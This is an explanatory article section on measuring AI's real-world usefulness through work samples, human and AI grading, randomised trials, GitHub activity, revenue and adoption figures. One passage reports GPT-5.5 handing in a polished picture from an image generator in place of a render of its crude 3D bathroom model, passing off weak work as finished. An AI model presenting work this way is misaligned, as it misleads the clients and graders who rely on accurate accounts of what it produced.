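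The people who build a work sample decide how hard it is, as exam writers do. APEX-Agents tests banking, consulting and legal tasks, which language models helped make harder during a review. The best score in February was 30%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to the fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and finance. They left out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model they tested scored 12%.

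None of these percentages measures the share of work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out teamwork, contact with clients, and anything graders can't easily inspect on a screen, such as the server side of a website. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work, even if the graders are always right.

Epoch AI came closer to testing an ordinary job by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and making them find the relevant context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The score is the share of the marking scheme they satisfied, and reaching 65% on that measure is easier than completing 65% of the tasks to an acceptable standard. On the freelance projects, which give no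 partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

### The cost of human graders

Work samples test much that exams leave out, such as whether a model can handle a dozen files, keep them consistent and produce something a client can use. But a finished product has no answer key, so someone has to judge it. GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes.

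Graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time in the first study, but this is weak evidence that they could agree on which work was good. Nearly every project failed, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

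Human grading is also slow. For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine comparisons of each model's work on each of 220 tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Grading one model therefore took about 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year. Grading a model on the 240 freelance projects took about 137 hours, with three graders each spending an average of 11.4 minutes per project.

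AI graders are cheaper but not yet good enough to replace people. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

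Such a judge can go wrong, as one of GPT-5.5's projects shows. GPT-5.5 was supposed to redesign a bathroom in 3D and provide a realistic picture of the result. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator rather than the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right program, which AI agents often struggle to do. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

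Work samples go out of date as well. About 5% of the GDPval tasks that Brand and Burnham could inspect are set in a period that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### What randomisation adds

Work samples show what AI can produce, but companies also want to know whether their employees work better with it. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to find out, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The difference between them has two parts:

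observed difference = effect of AI + difference that would exist without AI

Suppose that programmers use AI for easy tasks, which would take three hours by hand, and do harder five-hour tasks themselves. If AI slows them down by 20%, the easy tasks take 3.6 hours. A manager who compares 3.6 hours with five would conclude that AI saves 28% of the time, although it added 36 minutes to each task it was used for. In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks. Both groups then get a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so on average task difficulty doesn't bias the comparison.

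The medical study in which people with a chatbot did no better than a control group was a trial of this kind. METR, the organisation behind time horizons, ran one on programmers in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly assigned 246 real tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

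The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but their working time had increased by 19%. Even experienced professionals who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may be badly wrong.

The trial is much weaker evidence about AI and programming in general. Its 16 developers already knew their code very well, which left less for an AI to add, and the tools they used are now far out of date. Other studies of AI agents for coding have found productivity gains of 35 to 40%.

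Trials of AI also have problems that trials of drugs mostly avoid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including people in the control group who use AI anyway and companies that update a model halfway through a study. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 70 with it, but a third of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group then averages 90 minutes, so the researchers measure a saving of 22% instead of 30%. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, it gets harder to find a control group that doesn't use it.

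Researchers can avoid the problem of updates by using one fixed version of a model throughout a trial, as these guidelines recommend, but that version is more likely to be obsolete when they publish. This is the main weakness of trials as a measure of progress. A trial gives a good estimate of one tool's effect on one group of people, but by the time someone repeats it with a new model, the people and their habits have changed too.

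### More code, but not much more software

A helpful tool may still have little effect on what a company produces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first generation completed lines of code as people typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside them, and the newest tools carry out tasks on their own. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

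| Measure of activity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple production formula shows what that implies:

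*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is finished output, *C* is the amount of code and *H* is human work on it, such as reviewing. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption. If *C* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

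Some of the increase may not be due to AI, because the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. They also tried the same method on coding tools without AI. But matching on past activity can't fully account for someone who starts using an AI agent because she is about to begin a big project.

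The results were even weaker among software users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more slowly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces in the study. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find the good ones. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might have helped more.

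Unlike an exam, a count of releases measures whether better coding leads to more software that people can use. But it is a poor measure of the model, because a new model could write much better code and have almost no effect on releases if the same number of people had to review the code.

### Revenue, adoption and AI's share of research

Economic records, such as revenue, are the measure least like an exam. If customers keep paying for a model, that is evidence that the model is useful in practice, including in ways no test-maker thought of. Training on similar questions also raises an exam score more easily than it raises revenue. But revenue depends on price, which can change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

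OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is an example. The company charges developers by the token, a small unit of text, and IBTimes UK reports that the new model's tokens are 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's. The new model also scored higher on the GDPval v2 assignments while using 22% fewer output tokens. If customers gave it the same work, OpenAI would earn about 38% less from output tokens (1 − 0.80 × 0.78) for a better product. Revenue would rise only if customers bought enough extra work to more than make up for the drop.

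The companies produce their own revenue figures. These are checked best when a company prepares to sell shares to the public in the United States, because it must then file an S-1, a document that includes audited accounts. Anthropic's became public in October 2026. But auditors don't normally check the other statistics in an S-1, which can matter more for measuring progress. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives no updated revenue or number of active users for Claude Code, the company's coding product. The filing does report that the top 5% of business users of Claude Code spent about 20 times as much as the average business user without it. Revenue can therefore grow because a few people use AI much more, while most hardly change their habits.

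Adoption figures come from AI companies or from surveys of firms. By OpenAI's count, weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI also found that use grew faster when benchmark scores improved. This is some evidence that the scores track something customers value, but OpenAI sells the models, and outsiders can't easily check its data. A figure per active user also leaves out everyone who stopped using the product.

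Government statisticians who survey firms about AI use have no commercial interest in the answers, but a firm that answers "yes" may have thousands of employees using AI or only one. Adoption also depends on regulation and habit. If a regulator allowed hospitals to use an existing model for diagnosis, adoption could jump without any change in the model. Firms can also take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. Patwardhan and colleagues give this delay as a reason to test models directly instead of waiting for economic data.

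Demand on freelance marketplaces changes faster, because clients decide what to buy one project at a time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The findings come from records of what clients asked for and offered to pay, which are better evidence than their opinions of AI. But both companies profit from AI-related work, and the shift in demand could reflect fashion or the wider economy as well as what AI can now do.

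The share of AI research done by AI is hard for outsiders to measure, though it might seem the most direct measure of progress because that research produces the next models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, but the company produced that figure itself and decides what counts as a contribution. Outsiders can count only public code that carries an AI tool's label, and developers can switch the labels off. Amplifying, which counts this code, therefore treats its totals as minimums.

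Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't mean that AI does 90% of the research. If Anthropic's staff wrote as much code as before and Claude wrote another nine times as much, Claude's share would be 90% even though it had replaced none of their work. On GitHub, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by less than a third, so a large share of the code may contribute a much smaller share of the results. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks are more informative, because an agent gets credit only for finishing the task. But these estimates also come from the company that built the agents.

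The table compares these measures with exams. The entries for speed and cost are rough estimates, apart from the grading hours.

| | Speed | Cost | Realism | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exams** | Hours or days after a model's release | Low, because a computer can mark most of them | Low, with short questions that include all the facts | Good under fixed conditions, until the best models saturate the exam |
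| **Work samples** | Days or weeks | High, at about 140 to 2,000 hours of grading per model | Fairly high for the product, but without clients or colleagues | Moderate, because tools, budgets and graders change |
| **Field trials** | Months or longer | High, because people have to do the work under controlled conditions | High for the people and tasks in the trial | Poor, because each trial uses different people, tasks and models |
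| **Economic records** | Months to years after an ability appears | Low for those that companies already keep | Highest, because people are spending their own money or doing their usual work | Long series are possible, but prices, rules and definitions change |
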